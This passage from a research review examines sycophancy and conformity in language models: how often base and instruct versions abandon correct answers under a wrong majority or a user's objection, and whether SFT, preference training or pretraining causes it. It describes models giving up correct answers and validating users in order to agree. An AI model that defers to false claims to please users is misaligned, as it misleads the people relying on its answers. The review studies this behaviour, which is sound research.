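In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) examined repetition directly in seven base and eight instruct models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2. The models classified nouns as living or nonliving, and each noun appeared four times with other nouns in between. Ren and Wang measured the log-odds of the correct answer over the incorrect one, and how much they had increased by the fourth appearance.

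Repetition increased the lead by 5.04 to 6.89 in every base model, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer by roughly 150 to 980. It made no difference whether 1 or 15 other nouns separated the appearances. Most instruct models gained less, and their gains usually shrank as the gap widened. In two of them, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, repetition reduced the lead.

Ren and Wang tested what the base models were using by replacing the earlier answers with dots while leaving the repeated nouns in the prompt. The base models then gained only about 15% as much as before, so most of the effect had come from seeing the earlier answers. Seven of the eight instruct models now had a smaller lead on the repeated noun than on its first appearance. Disabling the attention heads that retrieve earlier occurrences sharply reduced the effect of repetition in base models but not in instruct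 models.

These results support the idea that base models rely more on answers already in the prompt. But the task differed from Asch's experiment because repetition made the correct answer more likely and there were no other speakers to disagree with. Base models might reuse earlier answers much less when those answers contradict facts learned in training.

Two findings also suggest that copying is only part of the explanation. Ren and Wang's Mistral 7B base model responded strongly to repetition, like all their base models, but the Mistral base model in Zhu and colleagues' experiment seldom followed the majority. Models also yielded more to varied conversational answers than to a list of bare choices, although they should have yielded less if they were copying identical lines. They might instead have learned that people in a conversation tend to agree, even when each speaker uses different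 words.

### How far the comparison isolates tuning

Zhu and colleagues scored each model on its own known items, so the base and instruct versions in a pair answered different sets of questions. This could explain part of the difference in how often they yielded. Suppose a test has 200 four-option questions. The base version knows 100 answers and guesses another 25 correctly, while the instruct version knows 120 and guesses another 20 correctly. Both yield on 10% of the answers they know and 80% of their lucky guesses. The base version then yields on 30 of 125 items, or 24%, and the instruct version on 28 of 140, or 20%.

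The two versions respond to the majority in the same way, but the base version appears 4 points less steady. An artefact of this size could matter for Mistral and Qwen2, where the measured reduction was slight, but it is less likely to explain the clear reductions in Gemma-2 and Llama-3. The bias can also make a base model look steadier than it is. A base model that has trouble with the question format may get only the easiest questions right, which would make its answers on known items unusually hard to change.

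A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both versions answer correctly. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison, but it measures how stable a model's beliefs are, using only statements that both the base and instruct versions believe. The instruct version was more stable in 77.8% of the comparisons, though the size and direction of the difference varied. Some of the instruct models' greater steadiness therefore seems to remain when both versions are tested on the same items, but this experiment did not involve a majority.

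The comparison of base and instruct versions also used only one dataset, MMLU, and one prompt wording. The prompt ends by telling the model to take its turn, which instruct models have learned to do and base models have not. The base versions might have behaved differently if the transcript had ended with "Participant 7:".

Even with the same questions and a better prompt, the comparison wouldn't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training, and developers use different methods to make their instruct models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes Mistral-7B-v0.3's instruct version as trained with SFT but not RLHF, Llama-3.1-8B's as based on RLHF, and Qwen2.5-7B's as trained in several stages that include DPO. Zhu and colleagues tested earlier versions of the Llama and Qwen models, which may have been trained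 somewhat differently.

If that description is right, the Mistral pair comes closest to a test of SFT alone. Yielding fell only slightly in that pair, but it could not have fallen far, because the base version already yielded little. The large reduction in Llama-3 could have come from SFT, preference training or both. Even if preference training increased yielding, none of the four instruct models yielded more than its base version, which counts against one strong version of the preference-training view.

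All of the models date from 2024 and have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Size could change the comparison, as it did in the flipped-label experiments, where small models largely ignored the labels and large ones followed them. In Ren and Wang's tests of Qwen 2.5, the difference between base and instruct versions widened steadily from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because repetition helped the instruct models less as size increased. Tuning might therefore steady large models more than Zhu and colleagues' results suggest.

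A lower yielding rate isn't always an improvement, because a model that ignored other speakers would never follow a wrong majority but would also learn nothing from a correct one. Hussain and Nielbo measured both how often models kept a correct answer when their peers were wrong and how often they accepted a correct answer after making a mistake. On the MMLU subjects where the models could reliably work out the answers, letting them reason first was the only change that improved both. Zhu and colleagues tested factual questions only with wrong majorities, so their results can't show whether their instruct models had become better at judging what others said or just less responsive to it.

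Results from other studies conflict on whether base models yield more. Kumarappan and Mujoo's results for base and instruct models mostly match those of Zhu and colleagues. But *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that tuned models yielded far more than base models to misleading cues in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. In four of the five model families, the base version changed its answer 0.2% to 4% as often as the tuned version did.

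The exception was Qwen2.5, whose base version may not be a pure base model. Its developers used earlier instruct models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, so some effects of tuning could have entered during pretraining. Zhu and colleagues tested the base model from the previous generation, Qwen2. If its pretraining data also contained text written by or for assistants, that could help explain why tuning made so little difference to it.

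## The view that deference is set before preference training

The third view is that deference originates in pretraining or SFT. Researchers have tested it by giving the same questions to successive checkpoints of one model. These studies measure deference to a user, so they are only indirect evidence of how models respond to a wrong majority.

### Early results on base models

The disagreement goes back to 2022, when Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They gave Anthropic's models short biographies in which a user described their beliefs and then asked a question on a related topic. The larger models usually picked the answer that matched the user's views, and pretrained models did so about as often as models with RLHF. Perez and colleagues thought this tendency might come from online discussions between like-minded people.

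In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), Jerry Wei, who also led the flipped-label experiments, and colleagues attributed more of the deference to supervised training. None of their models had gone through preference training, but larger versions of Google's PaLM agreed with users more, and instruction tuning increased agreement further. The tuned models rejected plainly wrong sums when the user gave no opinion, but agreed with the same sums when the user endorsed them.

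The blogger nostalgebraist challenged the claim about pretraining in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size* (2023). OpenAI's base models showed little tendency to side with the user on questions from Perez and colleagues' tests. The three results concern different companies' models. Outsiders couldn't examine the training data or a checkpoint from each training stage, so they couldn't tell whether the models had learned different things in pretraining or had just reacted differently to the prompts.

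### Three open models, stage by stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, avoided this problem by using models whose developers release nearly all the training data and a checkpoint after each stage. They tested SmolLM3 3B from Hugging Face and OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B from the Allen Institute for AI. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, whose pretraining data are not public. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. SmolLM3's developers used a variant of DPO called APO and then merged the result with another checkpoint.

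Yang and colleagues ran three benchmarks on every checkpoint. SycEval is the closest to a majority experiment. It used 500 mathematical word problems and 500 medical questions, and whenever a model answered correctly, another model generated a wrong answer and support for it. The user's message stated the wrong answer either alone or with a claim of expertise, a short justification or a citation to a made-up paper. Each version came either after the model's answer or before the question in a fresh prompt, roughly where a majority's answers would go. The score is the share of these exchanges in which a correct answer became incorrect.

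The opinion benchmark reuses Perez and colleagues' biographies and measures how often the model sides with the user. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would score about 50%. The third benchmark, ELEPHANT, covers personal advice. A judge model marks whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the situation.

Yang and colleagues compared the SFT and preference-trained checkpoints of three models on three benchmarks. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. They concluded that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy, because the SFT checkpoints were on average about as sycophantic as the final models.

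SFT raised scores on two benchmarks and lowered them on a third. The opinion score rose from 71–72% in the base models to 80–92% after SFT, and the ELEPHANT score rose from 41–53% to roughly 75–84%. The SycEval score fell in all three families, from 65.9% to 53.4% in SmolLM3, from 78.4% to 60.5% in OLMo 3 and from 59.0% to 50.9% in Tülu 3. The base models' opinion scores lie between the early findings, well above chance but far below those of most finished models.

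The fall on SycEval came entirely from the maths problems. These are the percentages of exchanges in which each model gave up a correct answer:

| Model | Maths, base | Maths, after SFT | Medicine, base | Medicine, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.6 | 37.0 | 66.1 | 86.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 76.8 | 46.9 | 84.1 | 86.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 54.6 | 27.6 | 61.2 | 79.6 |

The small medical increase in OLMo 3 is within the margin of error, but the other two are large. A model that has become better at arithmetic can rework a problem and find that the user's answer is wrong. It usually can't check a medical fact this way. Hussain and Nielbo found the same division when a group gave the wrong answer. The group reversed most of the models' answers when the models had no way to check them.

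The mix of questions also affects the overall score, because only correct answers count and SFT changes which questions a model gets right. Judging from the published rates for Tülu 3, maths made up about a third of the base model's exchanges but more than half after SFT. If maths had stayed at a third, the overall score would have risen from 59% to about 62% instead of falling to 51%.

Yang and colleagues also had to prompt the base models differently. When the user objected to an answer, the base model's transcript ended with the label "Revised Answer:", a cue to give a new answer whether or not the objection was right. The tuned checkpoints received the same objection as an ordinary chat message. The label probably raised the base models' scores, so part of the apparent steadying effect of SFT on maths may come from the difference in prompts.

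ELEPHANT has different problems. Only 15% to 48% of the base models' replies were coherent enough to score. The increase after SFT came mainly from validation and avoidance of direct guidance. Of the three measures, accepting the user's framing is the closest to accepting a claim, and the base models already did this in 91% to 94% of their coherent replies to open-ended advice questions. The increase therefore has more to do with a soothing manner than with a greater readiness to accept what someone says.

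The comparison between SFT checkpoints and final models also understates how much later training mattered for opinions. OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint scored 79.6%, which is 85% of the final model's 93.5%. Measured from the neutral point of 50%, however, it had only 68% of the final model's bias towards the user. DPO then raised the score by 2.2 points, and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards raised it by another 11.7. The theory that models learn deference from raters' preferences doesn't predict an increase during that last stage.

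### What the training examples contain

To find out which data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues studied each final model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading text. Using 450 opinion questions, they compared the activations for answers that agreed with the user and answers that didn't, and took the average difference as a direction in the model's internal space. Adding this direction to Tülu 3's activations made its replies to 20 leading prompts more sycophantic, from 21.5 to 41.8 on a judge's scale of 0 to 100. The effect was similar for SmolLM3, but there was almost none at the layer selected for OLMo 3.

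Yang and colleagues then measured how far each kind of training example moved the activations in this direction. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, although preference examples scored somewhat higher in OLMo 3. The models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets. The researchers took this as further evidence that SFT gives a model more exposure to sycophancy.

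This evidence is weak because the direction may capture something other than deference. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of maths word problems about people, including one in which a farmer weighs his cattle to check a news report. High-scoring examples often contain named people and words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the scores may reflect a cheerful tone.

Counting examples is also inadequate because DPO learns from the contrast between two responses, so a small but consistent difference can matter even when both look ordinary. In all three families, the preferred responses scored higher than the rejected ones.

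Moreover, preference-trained models wrote many of the SFT examples. An SFT checkpoint could have learned to defer by imitating an assistant that had learned to do so from raters. The tendency would then appear before the model's own preference training but still come from another model's. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence because the developers of those assistants don't publish their training data.

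### Deference during pretraining

Deference can also appear before SFT. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) follows several models through pretraining and finds that deference develops differently across them. K2-Horizon 3.7B already gave way to users at the earliest checkpoint tested, with no lasting trend over 53 checkpoints from pretraining and mid-training (further next-token prediction, usually on a smaller and more carefully selected set of texts).

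In OLMo 3 7B, the change came when mid-training introduced text containing instructions and responses. The paper's score for yielding to the user rose from 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of mid-training. Developers release a base model only after mid-training, so OLMo 3's base model had learned from assistant-like text before SFT began. Comparing the base model with its SFT version would not show this increase.

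Apertus v1 8B yielded little until SFT, which raised its score from 0.10 to 0.27, and the final model reached 0.30. Its pretraining data also included instruction-style text, so such text doesn't always make a model defer. Deference did not first appear during preference training in any of these three models.

SmolLM3 changed a lot between the base model and SFT. In Yang and colleagues' tests, mid-training on reasoning examples reduced its SycEval score from 65.9% to 24.5% but raised its opinion score from 71.4% to 96.1%. SFT then raised the SycEval score to 53.4%. During mid-training, the model may have learned to defend its sums by reasoning through them, while also learning to tell users who stated their beliefs what they wanted to hear.

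### How neutral preference data can increase deference

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that preference training matters. The study used 1,000 MMLU questions that all 49 of its models answered correctly. The user then objected in one of 11 ways without suggesting another answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or saying "That's wrong! Try again." OLMo 3 7B changed its answer 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% in the final version.

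Nothing in the preference data obviously taught this. Only about 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs came from conversations with more than one exchange. The user corrected a fact in just 11 of them, and none of those rewarded the model for abandoning a right answer. Blank and colleagues also had Anthropic's Sonnet 5 judge every pair for agreement. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a false claim by the user, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. If the model had simply learned this pattern, it should have become more willing to correct users.

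Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that wrote the responses. In about half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Training on these pairs rewards whatever distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one, including habits that the prompts never bring out.

The pairs used in DPO imply a reward for each response y. If model C always writes the preferred response and model R always writes the rejected one, the reward that best explains the preferences is

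ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two writers give to the response. Any response that C is more likely to write than R therefore receives a positive reward.

When a user objected without naming an alternative, Qwen3-32B gave up its correct answer 13.6% of the time, while Qwen3-0.6B did so only 0.6% of the time. By this formula, giving way has a reward of about ln(13.6/0.6) = 3.1, and keeping the answer has a reward of about ln(86.4/99.4) = −0.14. The training prompts contain almost no objections, so the model being trained can learn to give way only if the difference between the two Qwen models on ordinary prompts generalises to conversations with objections.

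Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 versions of the OLMo 3 SFT checkpoint on responses from different pairs of models. The log ratio of the two models' rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in the trained versions' rates. When Qwen3-32B's responses were preferred and Qwen3-0.6B's were rejected, the trained version gave way 38.1% of the time. With the labels reversed, the rate was 0.6%, but that training also damaged the model in other ways, and its measured MMLU accuracy dropped from 56% to 39%.

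SFT on the preferred responses alone raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.3%, while six methods that learn from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses raised it to between 32% and 45%. Training on more pairs also increased the rate, from 14.3% with 10,000 of the Qwen pairs to 31.1% with 75,000. Removing the 60,000 seemingly most responsible pairs from the full dataset did not reduce the rate, so the signal must be spread thinly through the data.

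Tülu 3's original preference data came from a mixed pool of models, and GPT-4-style judgements determined which responses were preferred. DPO on this data reduced the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%. Both versions started from the same SFT checkpoint, so the preference data must have caused the difference.

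These results don't extend easily to majorities, because a majority always names an answer. When the user's objection named a specific wrong option, OLMo 3 gave way 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. Even a message saying only that "someone" thought the answer might be a particular wrong option changed more than 90% of the SFT checkpoint's answers. The model already tended to accept a named alternative before preference training, so that stage could not have increased the tendency much.

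Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint had more room to change, accepting a named wrong option 71.4% of the time, but DPO reduced this to 61.2%. The version trained on responses from the two Qwen models accepted named wrong options 59.7% of the time, even though it had become much more likely to give way to objections that named no alternative. Qwen3-32B itself accepted a named wrong option 54.0% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 59.1%, so training a model to prefer the larger one's responses would not be expected to make it accept such suggestions more often.

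Blank and colleagues did not test base models, so OLMo 3's base model might have had a higher rate than the 12.5% measured after SFT. If so, DPO would have undone some of SFT's improvement.

### Why the results differ

Preference training can also increase agreement where there is no wrong answer. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether Luna or Willow was the better name for a cat. He compared how often a model said yes to a neutral question with how often it said yes after the user wrote "I've settled on Luna." In OLMo 3.1 32B, the statement raised agreement by 19 percentage points before DPO and by 42 points after it. Training after the base stage also increased agreement with a stated choice in OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

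He found that all four finished models agreed more with a tentative suggestion ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?") than with a confident one ("Luna is the better choice, right?"), by 10 to 28 points. None of the base checkpoints showed a clear difference. A model can therefore be inclined to agree before SFT and still learn from later training which kinds of request to agree with.

The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points. The first nine rows come from Yang and colleagues, the next four from Blank and colleagues and the last from Parikh.

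| What the user does | Model | Base to SFT | Preference training | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for a wrong answer (SycEval) | SmolLM3 3B | down 12.5 | down 5.4 | down 5.4 |
| Argues for a wrong answer (SycEval) | OLMo 3 7B | down 17.9 | up 3.3 | up 4.1 |
| Argues for a wrong answer (SycEval) | Tülu 3 8B | down 8.1 | down 5.8 | up 0.6 |
| Describes their beliefs | SmolLM3 3B | up 20.4 | no change | down 0.1 |
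| Describes their beliefs | OLMo 3 7B | up 8.0 | up 2.2 | up 11.7 |
| Describes their beliefs | Tülu 3 8B | up 12.7 | up 7.2 | up 1.5 |
| Asks for personal advice (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 3B | up 35.4 | down 2.4 | up 0.3 |
| Asks for personal advice (ELEPHANT) | OLMo 3 7B | up 31.0 | up 4.0 | down 1.1 |
| Asks for personal advice (ELEPHANT) | Tülu 3 8B | up 27.0 | down 0.8 | up 0.3 |
| Objects without an alternative | OLMo 3 7B | not tested | up 19.1 | up 1.4 |
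| Objects without an alternative | Tülu 3 8B | not tested | down 4.4 | down 1.7 |
| Objects and names a wrong option | OLMo 3 7B | not tested | down 0.8 | down 2.2 |
| Objects and names a wrong option | Tülu 3 8B | not tested | down 10.2 | up 4.5 |
| Says they have made a choice | OLMo 3.1 32B | smaller change | up 23 | smaller change |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences between the tasks. Yang and colleagues and Blank and colleagues tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints before and after DPO. DPO had little effect when the user proposed a specific wrong answer but a large effect when the user merely objected. DPO might make a model much more likely to question its own answer without making it more likely to adopt someone else's.

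The measured effect of training also depends on the starting checkpoint. OLMo 3's SycEval score fell from 78.4% to 60.5% during SFT, then rose to 67.9% by the end of training, so the final model looks steadier than the base model but less steady than the SFT checkpoint. This may be why *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that training OLMo 3 7B as an instruct model reduced yielding overall. The same paper found that training it as a reasoning model increased yielding, although neither change exceeded about 0.15.

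Preference training can have opposite effects depending on the preference data. During this stage, OLMo 3's scores rose on all three of Yang and colleagues' benchmarks, while Tülu 3's fell on two of them. Blank and colleagues reproduced an increase in Tülu 3 by changing who wrote the responses, so the difference doesn't depend on anything peculiar to OLMo 3's pretraining. It isn't clear whether the same process explains Parikh's result, since he did not change the preference data.

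The most informative tests for wrong majorities are those in which a user names a wrong answer. Models already tended strongly to accept that answer before preference training, and the tendency did not increase much afterwards. This favours the view that deference is set earlier, but the evidence that SFT causes it is weaker. On SycEval, SFT made models steadier on maths but usually less steady on medical questions, and the base models' scores may be inflated. Also, no model with a full set of scores has more than 8 billion parameters.

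### Tests and training with several speakers

No published study appears to have run a wrong-majority test at every checkpoint of a model's training. Existing studies either compare base and instruct models using several speakers or test the training stages separately using a single user.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) measures conformity at each training stage, but defines it as giving the same answers as other models when asked separately. The researchers asked OLMo 3.1 32B to "Pick a word" about 200 times at each checkpoint. The base model never chose "serendipity", a common choice among other models, while the SFT checkpoint chose it 14% of the time. The share fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. SFT can make models answer alike even when they don't see each other's answers, but this may be unrelated to yielding to a group.

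*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) introduces KAIROS, a test that varies how much reason a model has to trust its peers, what the peers do and how confident the model is in its own answer. Current models had trouble both resisting misinformation from peers and using peers' answers to correct their own mistakes. The researchers tried to improve both abilities with prompting, supervised fine-tuning and several forms of reinforcement learning.

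This kind of training differs from the usual stages because its examples include other speakers. It can show whether SFT or reinforcement learning can change how a model treats peers, but not whether the usual versions of those stages do.

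## How a base model has to be asked

A base model continues documents. If an experimenter asks it the question about the atmosphere and tells it to reply with one letter, the most likely continuation may be a second quiz question or a remark by another speaker. The model may not write "B" even if it has learned that the gas is nitrogen. An instruct model treats the same prompt as a user's message and writes an assistant's reply. Two versions of a model can therefore perform different tasks when given the same text, which complicates every comparison between a base model and a later checkpoint.

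Researchers question a base model with a continuation-style prompt, an unfinished document whose natural next words are the answer. The simplest kind gives the question and its options and ends with "Answer:". Researchers keep only the first answer, since the model may go on to generate more questions.

When the prompt includes a majority's answers, its last line also determines whose answer the model predicts. If the prompt ends with "Participant 7:", the model predicts the answer of another group member, who may well agree with the rest, whereas if it ends with "Correct answer:", the model predicts an answer key. An experimenter could try both endings to see whether a model that yields with the first still gives the correct answer with the second.

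### One item in four forms

Suppose again that the correct answer, nitrogen, is option B and that six participants have chosen A, oxygen. A transcript would give the question and options, then "Participant 1: A" through "Participant 6: A", and stop after "Participant 7:". A base model can easily continue this, but the format encourages it to predict a person who agrees. The transcript in *Conformity in Large Language Models* instead ended with an instruction to take a turn.

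A question-and-answer prompt starts with a few solved examples, such as a question about the nearest planet to the Sun followed by "Answer: C". The atmosphere question follows, then a statement that six people chose A, and a final "Answer:". The examples show the base model that it should give the correct letter. But they can also teach it to follow the group if the groups in the examples were right, or to ignore it if they were wrong. If most of the example answers are A, the model may favour A for that reason.

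A chat template puts the question and the six answers between markers that open and close the user's turn, then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. An instruct model's fine-tuning uses this layout throughout. A base model's training data may contain little of it, so the model might produce almost any text next. Giving both versions the same template therefore does not make them equally able to use it.

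The fourth method, scoring the option letters, can be combined with any of these layouts. The experimenter doesn't let the model write, but reads off the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest. The score for a letter L is usually

p(L) / (p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D))

Rescaling the option letters' probabilities to add up to 100% always produces an answer, even when the model was about to write something else. Suppose a base model gives A a probability of 0.5%, B 0.3%, and C and D 0.1% each, with the other 99% going to tokens that aren't option letters. After rescaling, A has 50% and B has 30%. If the majority chose A, and the model favored another letter before seeing the majority's answer, the experimenter records a switch, although the model would have written an option letter only 1% of the time.

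*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) checked letter scores against the answers that models wrote. The two methods agreed on 94% to 100% of prompts for five instruct models and several other fine-tuned checkpoints. Letter scoring was less reliable for base models, which seem to need it most. When these models read plain text, the two methods agreed on only 60% to 93% of prompts in the main comparison. In a smaller check, agreement was 56% for Gemma-2-2B, which often began its answer with a new line.

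### Do base models ignore misleading cues?

Papers disagree about whether base models give way at all, and these details settle the disagreement. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, which Gupta, Zhang, Jin and two colleagues released in July 2026, attributed the tendency largely to training after the base stage. Three months later, *Many Biases, One Circuit* found that most base models often give way when the prompt is plain text.

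Neither paper tested a majority. The July experiments used seven kinds of misleading cue from an existing benchmark:

- a user's suggestion of a wrong answer
- a fake earlier turn in which the assistant had already chosen it
- an irrelevant argument for it
- a true but irrelevant fact about it
- solved examples with wrong answers
- solved examples in which the word "squares" goes with a particular option
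- solved examples that reward judging decisions by their outcomes

The October experiments used the first six. None of these cues includes several speakers who agree. The user's suggestion is closest to a majority of one, and a solved example that answers the same question wrongly somewhat resembles a single earlier participant in a transcript.

Both papers count a flip when a model switches from a correct answer to the cued option. In July, the researchers compared total numbers of flips. By that measure, four of the five base models had only 0.2% to 4% as many flips as their instruct versions. But the base versions started with far fewer correct answers, so they had fewer chances to flip.

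Suppose a base model answers 30 of 100 items correctly on its own and flips on 6 of those 30, while its instruct version answers 90 correctly and flips on 18. Both flip on 20% of the items they answered correctly alone. As a share of all 100 items, however, the rates are 6% and 18%, so the base model appears to yield a third as often.

Counting every prompt on which a model chooses the cued option can instead overstate how often it yields. If the base model also chooses that option on 40 of the 70 items it didn't know, its total is 46%. The same behaviour can give a rate of 6%, 20% or 46%, depending on which items are counted. Even the 20% is imprecise, because with only 30 known items the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 37%.

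The July counts allow a rough correction. The table gives flips as a share of the items on which each model either flipped or kept its correct answer. These rates are somewhat too high because they leave out known items on which the model switched to a third option.

| Model | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 of 3,173 (0.3%) | 5,953 of 12,686 (46.9%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 of 3,987 (1.6%) | 5,222 of 16,458 (31.7%) |
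| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 95 of 1,437 (6.6%) | 5,626 of 11,290 (49.8%) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 of 3,707 (7.6%) | 7,146 of 11,046 (64.7%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 of 10,248 (54.5%) | 3,677 of 15,583 (23.6%) |

Mistral's base version had 1.7% as many flips as its instruct version, while its flip rate on questions it had answered correctly was about 13% as high. Restricting the comparison to those questions narrows the gap, but the base models other than Qwen2.5 still flipped much less often than their instruct versions.

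The prompt format could explain the rest. The researchers gave each base model the same prompts as its instruct version, and a base model that can't use the chat template may give the same letter whatever the question. A model that always chose C would get about a quarter of four-option questions right and would never flip. It would appear to know those answers and resist the wrong majority, even though its output didn't depend on the question or the cue.

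The July paper also tested whether a base model's activations distinguished prompts on which its instruct version had flipped from those on which it had held firm. The researchers measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen resisted one, so 0.5 is chance. In the four families other than Qwen, AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.09 higher with the cue than for the same questions without it.

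This test used the same prompts, so it has the same weakness. It also relied on the instruct model's flips, although a base model might yield on different questions. The exception was the user's suggested answer, the cue most like a majority. It improved the score by 0.17 on average, so it had some effect on the base models.

### The same models in plain text

In October, Gupta and colleagues tested six models in both formats. For plain text, they removed the chat template and ended the prompt with an answer marker. They compared the two versions of each model only on items that both had answered correctly in that format, which avoids the denominator problem. These are the percentages of flips, with the number of shared items in brackets:

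| Model | Plain text: base | Plain text: instruct | Chat template: base | Chat template: instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.9 | 62.4 (93) | 0.0 | 62.2 (37) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5 | 25.1 (207) | 2.0 | 37.3 (51) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1 | 58.4 (173) | 0.0 | 47.5 (40) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8 | 19.3 (254) | 45.9 | 14.5 (207) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 24.8 | 7.8 (294) | 20.5 | 14.8 (88) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1 | 43.0 (142) | 19.4 | 77.4 (31) |

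In the chat template, tuning seemed to raise the flip rate in four models. In plain text, three of those increases disappeared or reversed. Tuning significantly reduced flips there in four of the six models and made no clear difference in Gemma-2-2B. Only OLMo-2's instruct version flipped more than its base version. That increase was barely significant when the researchers scored letters (p = 0.04) and not significant when they read the answers the models wrote (p = 0.21).

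Without a cue, the four base models that appeared steady in the chat template answered only 11% to 16% of questions correctly in that format, which is worse than guessing among four options. Gupta and colleagues concluded that base models rarely flip in this format because they rarely answer correctly. That explains the small number of flips, but not why the Llama base model flipped on none of the 40 items it had answered correctly. A fixed preference for one letter could explain both.

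The results also make Qwen2.5-7B, the exception in the July paper, look less unusual. When prompted in plain text, its base version has a flip rate in the middle of the range. The base version stands out for its ability to answer questions in a chat template, perhaps because of the assistant-written text in its pretraining data.

Base models also respond much more to some cues than to others. In the July counts, among items where the model either flipped or held its answer, Qwen2.5-7B's base version gave way to a fake earlier answer on 95% and to a user's suggestion on 25%. The instruct version gave way on 28% and 13%, respectively. The base model was most likely to repeat a wrong answer placed where its own answer would go, as expected of a text predictor. An average over several cues could therefore be a poor measure of how either version responds to a majority.

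How the researchers read the answers also changed the size of the effect. The plain-text flip rate for the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 51% with letter scores to 35% with written answers, and the rate for Gemma-2-9B's base version fell from 71% to 57%. The base versions still flipped more than the instruct versions in both cases, so the direction of these results is more reliable than any particular rate.

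### Learning to answer at all

If a base model already follows misleading cues in plain text, it might also follow them in a chat template once it has learned to answer in that format. Gupta and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 examples from Tülu 3's SFT data, all ordinary requests and replies without misleading cues. They used LoRA, which trains small added sets of weights, for only 50 steps.

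They then tested the model on 400 items on which Llama's instruct version had flipped. Before this training, the base model chose the cued option on about a fifth of such items in the chat template. After training on 200 examples, it did so on 86% to 94%, depending on which examples the researchers had drawn. Tülu 3's own SFT checkpoint, trained on 939,000 examples, chose the cued option on 80%. Even training on 200 programming examples raised the base model's rate to between 81% and 91%.

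These are shares of all prompts, including questions the model couldn't answer. Without a cue, the models trained on generic examples got 48% to 54% of the items right, compared with 73% for the SFT checkpoint, so many of their cued answers did not replace a correct answer. In a second test, on 383 items chosen without regard to any model's answers, the cue raised the probability of the cued option by 47 percentage points in both the model trained on 200 examples and the full SFT checkpoint.

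Training on so few examples is unlikely to have taught the model to defer from scratch, especially as none showed anyone deferring to a wrong answer. More probably, the examples taught it to answer in the chat format, which exposed a tendency it already had from pretraining. The assistant in the examples always did as it was asked, which could encourage agreement, but the programming examples had nearly the same effect even though they contained little that resembles a disagreement.

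Placing eight ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant before the question produced part of this effect without training. The exchanges appeared either in the chat template or as plain questions and answers without role markers. The table gives the results for the 383 items.

| Llama-3.1-8B version and prompt | Correct without a cue (%) | Flips among known items (%) | Rise in probability of cued option (points) |
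|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 48 | 77 (of 183) | 31 |
| Base, chat template | 3 | 0 (of 11) | 6 |
| Base, eight earlier exchanges with roles | 25 | 46 (of 97) | 14 |
| Base, same exchanges without roles | 14 | 0 (of 53) | 4 |
| Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint, chat template | 56 | 63 (of 216) | 47 |

With only the chat template, the base model had just 11 known items. It flipped on none of them, but 11 items are too few to show that it was steady, because a model that flipped on 20% of its known items would still flip on none of 11 about one time in twelve. With the eight exchanges in the prompt, the same model flipped on almost half of a much larger set.

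The exchanges without roles had no such effect, even though the model answered 53 items correctly with them. On the 41 items it answered correctly with both sets of exchanges, it flipped on 19 when the roles were marked and on none when they weren't. The role markers therefore did more than make correct answers possible, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison and the 41 items came from only 11 questions.

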